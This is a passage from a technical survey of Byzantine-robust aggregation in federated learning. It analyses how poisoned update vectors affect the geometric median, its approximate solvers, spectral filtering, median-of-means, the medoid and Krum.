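| 8 | R | 2R | 2R |

At f = 5 every point between the two groups is a median, so the sum of distances to the honest vectors depends on which one the server returns. When f is greater than 5, the median is at the injected vectors, and that sum grows without limit as R does. The total over all vectors then falls as the adversary adds more vectors at R, because fewer honest vectors remain at a distance from the output.

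No rule can guarantee a finite cost factor when half the inputs are poisoned. If five vectors are at 0 and five are at R, either group could be the honest one. OPT is zero in both cases, so a finite factor would require the rule to return both 0 and R. Allouah and colleagues use the same reasoning for their own measure of robustness. Unlike the earlier argument about the breakdown point, this argument also excludes a rule that always returns 0.

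### What a high total tells a defender

The server can compute the total objective, but it cannot compute the honest cost without knowing which vectors are honest. As long as the injected vectors are a minority, the total differs from the sum of their distances from z by at most OPT. A total far above its usual level is therefore good evidence that some vectors are far from z. These vectors are not necessarily hostile, because a device with unusual data or a faulty sensor can also produce them.

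A remote vector may do no damage to the exact median, for example when all the honest vectors agree. The inflated total is dangerous mainly when the server only approximates the median and sets its tolerance as a fraction of the total.

The individual distances from the median are more informative than their sum. No honest vector can be further from the median than OPT·n/(n − 2f), because its distance alone would then exceed the ceiling on the honest cost. On the ring this cutoff is 13.3, so the injected vectors at R = 100 cannot be honest. To use this test, the server needs an upper estimate of OPT, perhaps from earlier rounds that it trusts, and an upper limit on f. The sum is also less sensitive to a single distant vector when the group is large. If 1,000 vectors each lie about one unit from the median, an extra vector at distance 100 raises the total by only about 10 per cent.

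A low total does not rule out an attack, because an adversary can cause the same damage without any remote vectors. If f injected vectors produce a median x*, the adversary can move them all to x* without changing the output. The honest vectors' combined pull at x* was weak enough for f unit pulls to offset, so f vectors at x* can also offset it. The injected vectors then add nothing to the total.

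On the ring, the adversary can put both injected vectors at (0.49, 0). The median is still (0.49, 0), as it was when they were 1,000 units away, but the total drops from 2,007.5 to 8.48. That is lower than the total of 10 for ten honest vectors spaced evenly around the same circle. In the example on a line, putting the injected vectors at 1 gives a total of 5, the same as for ten honest vectors split evenly between 0 and 1. Moving the two injected vectors to 1,000,000 would raise the total to 2,000,003 and leave the set of medians unchanged.

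## How an inflated total misleads an approximate solver

The limits on the geometric median's position and its total distance to the honest inputs apply to the exact minimiser, which a server rarely has. No general formula gives that point, so a solver improves a guess until F, its total distance to all inputs, is close enough to the smallest possible. In many solvers, the tolerance is a percentage of that minimum, so the result is a *relative-error minimiser*, a point x with F(x) ≤ (1 + γ) min F for some small γ such as 0.001. An adversary can make min F arbitrarily large, and the set of acceptable points grows with it.

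### An error that grows with the total

Chen and colleagues give a limit on this error. Suppose that at least (1 − α)n of the received vectors lie within distance r of the origin, with α below one half. Every relative-error minimiser x then satisfies

‖x‖ ≤ 2(1 − α)r/(1 − 2α) + γ·min F/((1 − 2α)n).

The first term is the bound that the triangle inequality gives for the exact median. The second comes from approximating the median and is at most γ/(1 − 2α) times the length of the longest received vector.

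The proof extends the triangle-inequality argument for the exact median, which shows that moving from the origin to x raises the total by at least (1 − 2α)n‖x‖ − 2(1 − α)nr. The total cannot rise if x is the exact median, but it can rise by at most γ·min F if x is a relative-error minimiser, because F is at least min F at the origin and at most (1 + γ) min F at x. Combining these limits on the rise and solving for ‖x‖ gives the bound.

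For example, suppose eight honest vectors lie at 0 on a line and two injected vectors lie at R = 1,000,000. The exact median is 0. At a point x between the two groups, the total distance is 8x + 2(R − x), or 2R + 6x. With γ = 0.001, the solver may exceed the minimum of 2,000,000 by 2,000, so it may return any point up to 2,000/6, or about 333. The lemma gives the same figure. The total distance from that point to the honest vectors is about 2,667, compared with 0 at the exact median. The solver may well return a better point, but its guarantee allows this one.

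With nine honest vectors at 0 and one injected vector at R, a solver that only guarantees a total distance within a factor of 1 + γ of the minimum can return any point between 0 and γR/8. Because the attacker can make R arbitrarily large, a relative-error guarantee with a fixed γ has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the average. The average still moves much farther, 800 times as far at γ = 0.001.

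### Limiting the allowance

The server can limit the second term by discarding long vectors before it runs the solver. In Chen and colleagues' method, the server averages the gradients in batches and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. They propose discarding batch averages longer than a threshold proportional to d, the number of model parameters, and setting γ = 1/N, where N is the total number of training examples. With high probability, this keeps the average of every batch that has no hostile machine. The extra error is then of order d/N, while the method's main error is of order √(dq/N) with q hostile machines. For 10,000 parameters, a million examples and four hostile machines, the extra error is 0.01 and the main error is 0.2, ignoring constants.

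In the ten-vector example, a threshold of 100 removes both injected vectors at R = 1,000,000. If the adversary moves them to 100 to avoid removal, the smallest total is 200, and a relative-error minimiser with γ = 0.001 is at most 0.033 from the honest vectors. Choosing the threshold requires knowing roughly how long honest vectors are. If the server receives model parameters instead of gradients, it should measure their distance from the current model, because parameters need not be near zero.

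Another remedy is an absolute tolerance, which accepts any x with F(x) ≤ min F + ε. The extra term becomes ε/((1 − 2α)n), which does not depend on the received vectors. With ε = 1, the solver's answer in the example is within 1/6 of the honest vectors for every R. Pillutla and colleagues use this kind of tolerance in their analysis.

The solver must then do more computation as R grows, because one unit is a smaller and smaller part of the total. Eventually, ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent a difference that small. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 2 billion are 128 apart. At R = 1 billion, a server that stores the total in this format gets the same value at 0 as at 10, although the true total is 60 higher at 10.

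### Weiszfeld's algorithm

The best-known solver repeats a weighted average:

1. Choose a starting point x.
2. Compute the distance from x to each received vector.
3. Give each vector a weight of one over its distance.
4. Move x to the weighted average of the vectors, and return to step 2.

If the geometric median is not one of the received vectors, it is the weighted average of those vectors with these weights, so the algorithm stays there once it arrives.

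The total never rises from one guess to the next. Pillutla and colleagues show this by replacing each distance s with ½(s²/η + η), where η is the vector's distance from the current guess. This substitute is never smaller than s and equals it at the current guess. The substitutes add up to a weighted sum of squared distances plus a constant, and the new guess, a weighted average of the vectors, minimises this sum. The true total at the new guess is therefore at most the substitute total at the new guess, which is at most the true total at the old guess.

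If a guess lands on a received vector, step 3 divides by zero. The classical version then stays at that vector, even if it is not the median. Cohen and colleagues warn that the algorithm may converge very slowly or not at all.

In the example with eight vectors at 0 and two at R, suppose the solver starts at the average, R/5. At any guess x between the groups, the honest vectors have a total weight of 8/x and the injected ones 2/(R − x). The next guess divides the line in inverse proportion to these weights, so the ratio of its distance from 0 to its distance from R is

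(2/8) · x/(R − x).

Each step therefore multiplies this ratio by f/(n − f), which is one quarter here. The ratio starts at one quarter, so after t steps the guess is at R/(1 + 4^(t+1)).

| Steps | Distance from the honest vectors | Distance when R = 1,000,000 | Excess over the smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R/5 | 200,000 | 60% |
| 1 | R/17 | 58,824 | 18% |
| 3 | R/257 | 3,891 | 1.2% |
| 5 | R/4,097 | 244 | 0.07% |
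| 9 | R/1,048,577 | 0.95 | 0.0003% |

After three steps the total is within 1.2 per cent of its minimum, but the guess is still 3,891 units away. Five steps are enough to satisfy γ = 0.001, but bringing the error below 1 takes nine. Any fixed number of steps leaves an error that is a fixed fraction of R, so fixing the number of steps doesn't bound the error independently of R.

Extra steps reduce the error quickly. In this example, one extra step compensates for a fourfold increase in R. The error shrinks more slowly when the adversary controls more vectors. With four injected vectors out of ten, each step multiplies the ratio by two thirds. Three steps then leave an error of about R/6, and it takes 34 steps to bring the error below 1.

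Much of this trouble comes from starting at the average, which the adversary has already moved. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2021) instead starts a smoothed version of the algorithm at the current global model. If that model is 10 units from the honest vectors in the example, three steps reduce the error to about 0.16, whether R is a million or a billion.

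A step from x is the combined pull at x divided by the sum of the weights. The pull is at most n, and the honest weights alone add up to at least (n − f) divided by the average honest distance from x. A step therefore cannot be longer than n/(n − f) times that average distance. If the starting point does not depend on the injected vectors, the error after a fixed number of steps stays bounded as R grows. The current model is such a starting point within a round, although hostile devices may have influenced it in earlier rounds.

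### Robust Federated Aggregation

Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), the method of Pillutla and colleagues, uses a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm. It weights each vector by the device's share of the data divided by the vector's distance or a small constant ν, whichever is larger, so it never divides by zero. Their experiments use ν = 10⁻⁶. The smoothing changes the objective only within distance ν of a received vector and does not limit the influence of a distant one.

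RFA fits federated learning because each step requires only a weighted average. The server sends its current guess to the devices, and each device computes its distance from that guess and its weight. A cryptographic protocol then gives the server the weighted average without revealing any device's vector. In a simple version with two devices, one adds a random number to its contribution and the other subtracts the same number, so the server can compute the correct sum without learning either contribution.

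The experiments allow three such averages per round, which takes three times as much communication as ordinary averaging. *FedSECA* (2024) also uses three when it tests RFA against other rules.

This secrecy makes norm trimming difficult, because the server has no access to the length of an individual vector. The server also cannot check the weights, so a Byzantine device can report a false weight and regain the influence it would have over an ordinary average.

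RFA's analysis allows the solver to start anywhere in the convex hull of the received vectors. The average always qualifies, however remote the injected vectors are. Let x₀ be the start and x* the exact median. When the devices hold equal amounts of data, RFA's objective is the average distance to the received vectors. After t steps, Pillutla and colleagues prove that this objective exceeds its minimum by at most

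2‖x₀ − x*‖²/(ν̂t) + ν/2,

where ν̂ is the smallest distance between a received vector and any guess before the last, or ν if that is larger. The bound grows with the square of the starting distance, which is R/5 when the solver starts at the average in the example.

The theorem excludes vectors that all lie on one line, but moving the honest vectors very slightly off the line barely changes the numbers. For R = 1,000,000, the theorem's bound on the excess over the minimum after three steps is about 1.7 million. The true excess is about 2,300, and even the average exceeds the minimum by only 120,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful here.

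Pillutla and colleagues rely on an older result that an absolute tolerance of ε on this objective adds at most ε/(1 − 2α) to the usual distance limit. That result holds for any R, but three solver steps do not guarantee any particular ε. Their original training theorem assumes the exact median. Their later summary of the work includes a separate term for the solver's error, but that term also takes ε as given.

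RFA's other stopping criterion depends directly on the inflated total, because the solver stops when a step changes that total by no more than one part in a million. Without the three-step limit, the solver would stop after 11 steps in the example, with an error of about R/16.8 million. That is 0.06 for R = 1,000,000 and 60 for R = 1 billion.

Pillutla and colleagues chose three steps because the solver usually came very close to the minimum within three to five steps in their tests. Their strongest attack reverses the average, which does not require vectors very far from the honest ones. If all the devices would otherwise send the same vector and the attackers hold a quarter of the total weight, the attackers need to send vectors seven times as long in the opposite direction. Three solver steps starting from the average then leave an error of about a tenth of an honest vector's length. An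 adversary who targets the solver can send much longer vectors.

Pillutla and colleagues later reported that a single step was also robust in a handwriting-recognition experiment. In the ten-vector example, one step from the average reduces the error from R/5 to R/17. This helps against moderately large vectors, but the error still grows without limit as R grows.

### What extra precision costs

The server could instead choose a smaller γ to make up for a larger R. To keep the error below 1 in the example, it needs γ below 3/R, which is 3 × 10⁻⁶ for R = 1,000,000. How much extra computation this takes depends on the solver.

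Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a relative-error minimiser in time of order nd log³(n/γ), where d is the number of dimensions. This is nearly linear in the size of the input, which contains nd numbers. The algorithm replaces F with a smooth function that is easier to minimise, then makes that function resemble F more closely in stages. At each stage the minimiser can move a long way in at most one direction, so the algorithm finds that direction, searches along it and corrects the remaining error with ordinary descent steps. The number of stages grows with the logarithm of n/γ.

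The same paper also gives a random-sampling method that takes time of order d/γ² and does not need to read every vector. It suits rough answers but becomes slow when γ is very small. If R rises from a million to a billion, γ must fall by a factor of 1,000. The nearly linear bound then roughly triples, while the sampling bound grows a millionfold. The bound for an earlier method by Chin and colleagues (2013) grows a hundred-millionfold.

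This slow growth also lets Chen and colleagues set γ = 1/N, which adds only a factor of log³ N to the time for computing the median. The nearly linear algorithm is mainly a theoretical result so far. Pillutla and colleagues consider its practical use unclear, and Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, warn that the constants hidden in such running times can be impractical.

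### Knowing when to stop

Even without an attack, a small excess in the total can accompany a larger error in position. Minsker and Strawn use four vectors at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose median is the origin. At (0.1, 0), the total distance to the vectors is only about 0.01 above its minimum of 4. Near the median, the excess grows with the square of the distance from the median, so a tolerance of 0.01 permits an error of 0.1.

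Minsker and Strawn prove a general lower limit on the excess, which converts a small excess into a small distance. If x is at distance D from the exact median, its average distance to the received vectors exceeds the minimum by at least

½ · aD²/(b²(D + b)).

Here a is the mean squared distance of the received vectors from their best-fitting line. The number b combines the averages of the vectors' distance from their mean, the square of that distance and its cube, all divided by a.

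The server does not know the minimum, so it cannot measure the excess directly, but it can measure the combined pull at x. If the length of this pull divided by n is less than ½ · aε/(b²(ε + b)), then x is within ε of the exact median. The rule works with any solver and requires no assumption about where the data came from.

However, the injected vectors do affect a and b. With eight honest vectors evenly spaced on the unit circle and two injected vectors at (R, 0), certifying an error below 0.1 requires the pull divided by n to be below about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ when R = 1 and below about 10⁻³⁰ when R = 1,000. The second threshold is far smaller than the rounding error of standard 64-bit arithmetic. The adversary can therefore prevent the test from certifying any answer, though it cannot make the test certify a wrong one. The rule also requires a to be positive, so it does not apply when all the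 vectors lie on one line.

Minsker and Strawn also give an algorithm that guarantees an absolute tolerance and calculates how many steps it needs. It starts at the average of the vectors, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the average distance from that point to the vectors. In the example with eight vectors at 0 and two at R = 1,000,000, it would run for about 1.5 million steps to guarantee an error below 1, whereas Weiszfeld's algorithm reaches that accuracy in nine steps. In practice, Minsker and Strawn prefer a version of Newton's method with their stopping rule, although they have no proof of how quickly it converges.

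A server that only needs to be near the honest vectors can use a looser test. Suppose that the honest vectors lie within r of some point z and that the combined pull at x has length P or less. Minsker's earlier argument about the cone of honest vectors still works if P is added to the f units of injected pull. As long as f + P is less than n − f, it gives

‖x − z‖ ≤ r/√(1 − ((f + P)/(n − f))²).

With two injected vectors out of ten and P = 1, the limit is 1.08r for every R, compared with 1.03r for the exact median. The test adds almost no computation, because the combined pull is the next Weiszfeld step multiplied by the sum of the weights.

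In the example on a line, the pull is 6 at every point between the two groups, so this test would reject the guess after three steps even though the total is within 1.2 per cent of its minimum. It would also reject every later guess that has not reached 0 exactly. The server must therefore also check whether any of the received vectors is the median. Eight vectors lie at 0, and the others pull with a force of 2, which is less than eight and so confirms that 0 is the median.

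## Small coordinated shifts in many dimensions

Even the exact geometric median can lie far from the honest average when the vectors have many entries. The limit on its error is a multiple of r, the radius of a ball that holds the honest vectors, and in many dimensions that ball is large. Suppose the honest vectors come from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, so each entry varies independently around 0 with a variance of 1. With d = 10,000, nearly every honest vector is about √d = 100 units from the mean, although along any single direction it is typically only about 1 unit away. If a tenth of the vectors are injected, the median could be up to about 101 units from the mean under the earlier bound, and a simple attack moves it by 11 units.

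### How the shift arises

Suppose a share α of the vectors is injected, all far out along the first axis. With plenty of honest vectors, symmetry keeps the median on that axis, at some distance t from the mean. Each injected vector pulls the median outwards with a force of one, however far away that vector is.

The honest vectors pull back only weakly. Seen from the median, a typical honest vector is √(t² + d) away and lies almost at a right angle to the axis, so on average only t/√(t² + d) of its unit pull points back towards the mean. The forces balance when

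(1 − α) · t/√(t² + d) = α.

If t is small compared with √d, the square root is close to √d, and the shift is

t ≈ α√d/(1 − α).

Without that approximation, it is α√d/√(1 − 2α). For α = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the two formulas give 11.1 and 11.2. Each honest vector then pulls back with a ninth of a unit, so nine of them offset one injected vector.

*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses this balance to prove that the shift grows at least in proportion to α√d. The proof uses honest data that do not vary along the attacked axis, which simplifies the calculation. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) states the result for the standard Gaussian. Collecting more vectors does not reduce the shift, because the number of vectors cancels out of the balance. For other honest data,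 the typical distance from the mean replaces √d, so differences between the sources' data also add to the shift.

A shift of 11 is small compared with a vector of length 100, but a training step follows the mean gradient, which can be much shorter. If the mean gradient has length 5 and the attack shifts the median in the opposite direction, the median ends up about 6 units past zero in that direction.

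The attack does not need long vectors either. The table shows how far the average and the median move when all the injected vectors lie at the same point.

| Distance of the injected vectors from the mean | Shift of the average | Shift of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11.2 |

At a distance of 11, the injected vectors are much shorter than the honest ones, so a limit on length would not remove any of them. The median moves ten times as far as the average because it stays at the injected vectors' position, where the pull of the honest vectors is too weak to move it.

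Limiting the vectors' lengths does not protect the average either. University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) explains that any cutoff that keeps the honest vectors must be at least a constant multiple of √d, and injected vectors at that distance can still move the average by about α√d. Taking the median of each coordinate separately has a similar weakness. With α = 0.1, an attack can move each coordinate's median by 0.14, which adds up to a distance of 14 over 10,000 coordinates.

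### What any rule could achieve

For Gaussian data, the best achievable error is of order α, whatever the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why no rule can do better, even with unlimited data. Two standard Gaussians whose means are 0.28 apart overlap so much that an adversary with a tenth of the vectors can add to each distribution what it lacks compared with the other. The server then receives the same mixture in both cases, so its output is at least 0.14 from one of the two means. In one dimension, the ordinary median attains exactly this limit.

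The limit is higher when the honest data can have heavy tails. If the only assumption is that their variance is at most σ² in every direction, no rule can guarantee an error below order σ√α. Suppose that 90% of the honest vectors are at 0 and the other 10% are all at one point 3.16σ away. The mean is 0.32σ from 0, and the variance is 0.9σ². If an adversary replaces that 10% with zeros, the server receives the same input as if every honest vector had been 0, so any output is at least 0.16σ from one of the two possible means.

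Sub-Gaussian distributions fall between these cases. Their tails shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's, but they need not be symmetric. With a variance of 1 in every direction, their limit is of order α√log(1/α). *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (Peng, Prasadan and Neykov, 2026) proves that, even when the honest noise has heavy tails, the injected vectors' contribution to the best possible error falls from order σ√α to order σα if that noise is symmetric or the server knows its distribution.

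The Tukey median is one rule that attains the Gaussian order in any dimension. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the vectors on one side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For α = 0.1 and unlimited data, its error is at most 0.84 by the bound in the University of Washington lecture, even in 10,000 dimensions. However, computing it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input.

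All of these rules also need enough honest data. Reducing the error to order α takes about d/α² vectors, or a million in the running example. If a server has only 100 workers, and each sends one vector from this distribution, even the average of the honest vectors typically misses the true mean by about 10.

### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

Spectral filtering removes most of the effect of the √d factor by examining one direction at a time instead of each vector's whole length. Along any one direction, the honest vectors have a variance of 1. If a share α of the vectors moves the average by s in some direction, those vectors must be about s/α from the mean in that direction, so they add roughly α(s/α)² = s²/α to the variance. When the injected vectors are 11, 100 and 1,000 units from the mean, as in the table, the variance along the attacked direction rises from 1 to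 about 12, 901 and 90,001. Injected vectors that point in many different directions stand out less, but they largely cancel in the average.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe several versions of the method. One of them works as follows:

1. Discard vectors that are implausibly far from a rough centre, such as the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction. The leading eigenvector of this matrix is the direction of largest variance.
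3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would produce, return the average.
4. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Keep the largest αn scores and set the others to zero.
5. Remove each vector with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, then return to step 2. Alternatively, reduce each vector's weight in the same proportion.

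When the injected vectors are at distance 100, the average is at 10. Each injected vector scores 90², or 8,100, while honest vectors score about 100. The injected vectors therefore have the highest scores, and the first round removes them all.

Less obvious attacks can make the filter remove honest vectors too. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the honest sample is well behaved and the variance is clearly too high, honest vectors have at most half of the total score. On average, a round therefore removes at least as many injected vectors as honest ones. Each round removes the vector with the highest score, so the process must end. In tests on real data with added outliers, a few rounds were usually enough.

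The adversary can still cause a small error by keeping the variance below the stopping threshold. If the filter stops at a variance of 2, a tenth of the vectors can lie up to about 3.5 units out in one direction and move the average by 0.35, regardless of d. The error is of order α√log(1/α) for sub-Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction, and of order σ√α if the variance is only bounded by σ². No rule can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor. For Gaussian data, a more elaborate filter reaches the smaller order α if the adversary can only add vectors.

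Unlike the geometric median, the method needs an upper limit on α and a good estimate of the honest variance. It also needs many vectors. With 100 honest vectors in 10,000 dimensions, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 121, so the attack with a variance of 12 would not stand out.

Filtering also requires more computation. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) gives running times of order αnd³ for filtering and nd for the geometric median, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the ratio is ten million. Approximate methods can find the direction of largest variance in time of order n²d, which is far less when the server has few vectors. The preprint also shows that practical versions of filtering for very large d can lose the dimension-free bound.

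*Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (Su and Xu, 2019) applies filtering to the gradients in each round of training. With q hostile machines, N training examples and d parameters, the model's error is of order √(q/N) + √(d/N), compared with √(dq/N) for the method of Chen and colleagues, which takes the geometric median of batch averages. For four hostile machines, a million examples and 10,000 parameters, this is 0.102 instead of 0.2, ignoring constants. With no hostile machines, the error would be 0.1. The result assumes that the model's error on unlimited data would be a strongly convex function of the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at no less than a fixed rate.

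The geometric median can still be useful inside such methods. *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector* (2022) projects the data onto fewer dimensions and uses the geometric median there as a centre for removing outliers. The centre's error grows with the square root of the number of remaining dimensions, so it is small when few remain.

### When the mean and the median differ without an attack

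The median can also differ from the honest average when nobody attacks, because skewed data have different means and medians. Waiting times with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1 have a median of 0.69. If a vector has 10,000 independent entries like this, the coordinate-wise median is off by about 0.31 in every entry, which puts it a Euclidean distance of about 31 from the mean.

The geometric median of the same vectors is off by only about 0.01. It is a weighted average in which each vector's weight is one over its distance from the median. In 10,000 dimensions those distances are all close to 100, so the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to the ordinary average.

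Minsker and Strawn turn this idea into a bound. Let D be the distance of a random honest vector from the geometric median, let E denote an average over the honest distribution, and let σ² be the largest variance in any direction. Then

distance between mean and median ≤ σ · √E[1/D²] / E[1/D].

The proof uses the fact that the median equals the weighted average and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality along each direction. The ratio is 1 if all the distances are equal, and can be large if a few vectors lie much closer to the median than the rest. The gap also never exceeds the square root of the total variance (the sum of the variances of all the entries). For the 10,000 waiting times, this limit is 100.

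Even without an attacker, a small group of identical honest vectors can create a large gap between the median and the mean, through the same effect as the coordinated attack. Suppose that 99 per cent of the honest vectors come from a standard Gaussian in a million dimensions and the other 1 per cent are all (10, 0, …, 0). The mean is only 0.1 from the origin and no direction has a variance above 2, but with enough data the median is exactly at (10, 0, …, 0), because each Gaussian vector pulls it back towards the origin by only about 1 per cent of a unit.

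Minsker and Strawn rule out such cases by requiring the honest vectors to have a bounded probability density, so that they cannot pile up at one point. They identify three classes of distributions for which the gap is at most a constant times σ, and the constant does not depend on d:

- Linear transformations of vectors with independent entries. Each entry has a bounded density, and its tails are slightly lighter than a finite variance alone would require.
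- Vectors with a suitably bounded density and variances of broadly similar size in different directions. Along each direction the tails must again be slightly lighter than a finite variance requires. The variances may fall gradually, for instance in proportion to 1/√j for the j-th direction.
- Vectors with such comparable variances plus independent noise, if the total variance of the noise is at most a fixed multiple of the total variance of the signal.

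The vectors in the first two classes may lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. These results do not cover updates that devices round to a few possible values, because such updates have no density.

### Averaging in groups before taking the median

The *geometric median of means* averages the vectors in groups, then takes the geometric median of those averages. Averaging reduces noise and skew. With m vectors in each group, an honest group average is typically √(d/m) from the mean instead of √d. But each injected vector can spoil a whole group, so if every one falls in a different group, the injected share rises from α of the vectors to αm of the groups.

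The table shows both effects for α = 0.01 and d = 10,000. The fourth column applies Minsker's earlier distance bound to the group averages, and the last column gives the shift caused by a coordinated attack on Gaussian data.

| Vectors per group | Share of groups spoiled | Typical distance of an honest group average from the mean | Limit on the error | Shift under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
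| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 31.6 | 31.8 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 25% | 20 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 40% | 15.8 | 21.2 | 14.1 |

The limit improves at first because it covers any arrangement of honest vectors at those distances, including very lopsided ones. Gaussian data are already symmetric, so grouping them only increases the damage. With 50 vectors per group, the adversary can corrupt half the groups, which removes the protection.

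The unspoiled groups must outnumber the spoiled ones, which also explains why the method of Chen and colleagues has an error of order √(dq/N). Tolerating q hostile machines requires a number of groups proportional to q, so each group average uses about N/q examples and has a sampling error of this order.

Grouping is most useful for honest data with heavy tails. If N honest vectors have a total variance V, Minsker proves that the error is below

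11√(V log(1.4/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires only that V is finite. In low dimensions, taking the median of the group averages coordinate by coordinate can give a better guarantee. In Minsker's comparison, the geometric version has the smaller bound only from about 165 dimensions for 90 per cent confidence, and from about 15,800 for 99 per cent.

For their three classes of distributions, Minsker and Strawn improve the bound to a constant times √(V/N) + σ√(k/N), where k is the number of groups. It holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−√k) once k is large enough. The earlier bound multiplies the total variance by a logarithm that grows with the required confidence, whereas in the new bound the confidence affects only the second term, which contains the variance in a single direction. Ignoring constant factors, with V = 10,000, σ = 1 and k = 100, the new bound is 110/√N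 and the old one is about 320/√N at the same confidence. The theorem assumes that none of the vectors are injected.

### How well grouping works in one dimension

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, analyse grouping with injected data. All of their results concern single numbers, for which the method takes the ordinary median of the group averages. The table gives the order of the error that remains with unlimited data. For finite variance and the lighter-tailed classes, the unit is the standard deviation.

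| Honest data | Median of means | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √α | √α |
| Infinite variance, but a finite moment of order 1 + r, with r between 0 and 1 | α^(r/(1+r)) | α^(r/(1+r)) |
| Sub-exponential (tails at most as heavy as an exponential's) | α^(2/3) | α log(1/α) or better |
| Sub-Gaussian | α^(2/3) | α√log(1/α) |
| A symmetric class that includes Gaussian and some heavy-tailed data | α | α |

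The method therefore matches the best rule up to a constant factor for heavy-tailed data and for the symmetric class. It is worse than the best rule for light-tailed data, because some of these distributions are skewed. The trimmed mean achieves the better rates for both light-tailed classes.

The exponent 2/3 comes from a trade-off in choosing the group size m. The gap between the mean and the median of the group averages shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The injected numbers contaminate a share αm of the groups. Because group averages vary by about 1/√m, this contamination shifts the median by about α√m. The two errors are both of order α^(2/3) when m is about α^(−2/3). For exponential waiting times with α = 0.001, the errors are approximately as follows.

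| Numbers per group | Error from skew | Error from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

The server must therefore choose the group size to suit the data. With groups of about 0.4/α numbers, the adversary can spoil at most 40 per cent of the groups, and the error has the best order possible across all distributions with finite variance. However, de Juan and Mazuelas prove that with groups of this size an adversary can cause an error of order √α even on Gaussian data. The trimmed mean needs no such adjustment, but existing guarantees for it cover injected shares only up to 13 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the median of means.

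The proof sorts the group averages and counts how many places the adversary can move the median. Vectors in several dimensions have no such order, so the argument does not apply to the geometric median of means. A server could apply the one-dimensional method to each coordinate, but errors of order √α in d coordinates can combine into an error of order √(αd), which brings back the factor √d.

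## Other rules built on sums of distances

The geometric median is a single point that can lie anywhere in space, and its sum includes the distance to every received vector. Several related rules differ in one or more of these features. The medoid must be one of the received vectors, Krum and the trimmed sum leave out the largest distances, and k-median uses several centres.

### The medoid

The *medoid* is the received vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. It minimises the same objective F as the geometric median, but only over the n received vectors. A server can find it by computing the distance between every pair of vectors (4,950 distances for 100 vectors), which takes time of order n²d. This method doesn't refine a guess, so it has no tolerance that a remote vector could inflate.

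The total still grows without limit, because the minimum over n candidates cannot be lower than the minimum over all points. The sum of distances from the medoid to the honest vectors is bounded, as it is for the geometric median, but the proof must compare the medoid with an honest vector rather than the best point z, which the server may not have received. Let m be the medoid and h any honest vector.

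1. Since h was also a candidate, F(m) ≤ F(h). Moving from h to m shortens the distance to each injected vector by at most ‖m − h‖, so H(m) ≤ H(h) + f‖m − h‖.
2. Average this over all n − f honest vectors h. The average of ‖m − h‖ is H(m)/(n − f). The average of H(h) is at most 2·OPT·(n − f − 1)/(n − f), because the distance between two honest vectors is never longer than the route through z.
3. Rearranging gives H(m) ≤ 2·OPT·(n − f − 1)/(n − 2f).

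When two of the ten vectors are injected, the ceiling is 2.33 times OPT, compared with 1.67 times OPT for the geometric median. The restriction always raises the ceiling by less than OPT.

Cambus and colleagues prove that the medoid lies within (3n − 2f)/(n − 2f) radii of the centre of the smallest ball around the honest vectors, or 4.33 radii in this case. In their worst example, just under half of the vectors are injected and the medoid is 2.24 radii from the centre.

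The restriction matters more in many dimensions. With the earlier Gaussian data in 10,000 dimensions, every honest vector is about 100 units from the mean, so an honest medoid is too. Two honest vectors are typically 141 units apart. A vector 50 units from the mean is only about 112 units from each honest vector, so it becomes the medoid if an adversary sends it. With 99 honest vectors and one injected vector, the adversary can choose any output within almost 100 units of the mean. The injected vector would move the geometric median by about one unit.

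Squaring the distances creates a different weakness, which Blanchard and colleagues use to motivate their own rule. Suppose the server returns the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One attacker sends a vector far from the others, which pulls the group's average towards it, and a second attacker sends that average. The average minimises the sum of squares, so the server selects the second attacker's vector. With eight honest vectors at 0 and one injected vector at R, the second attacker sends R/9. Its sum of squares is 0.89R², while each honest vector's is 1.01R². The attack fails with unsquared distances, because each honest vector's sum is 1.11R and the second attacker's is 1.78R. In their introduction, Blanchard and colleagues describe the vulnerable rule as minimising distances, but their argument requires squared distances.

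### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' remedy, *Krum*, scores each received vector by its distances to only its nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the lowest score. Distant vectors don't count towards any honest vector's score, so they cannot pull the result towards them. Scoring n vectors of dimension d takes time of order n²(d + log n).

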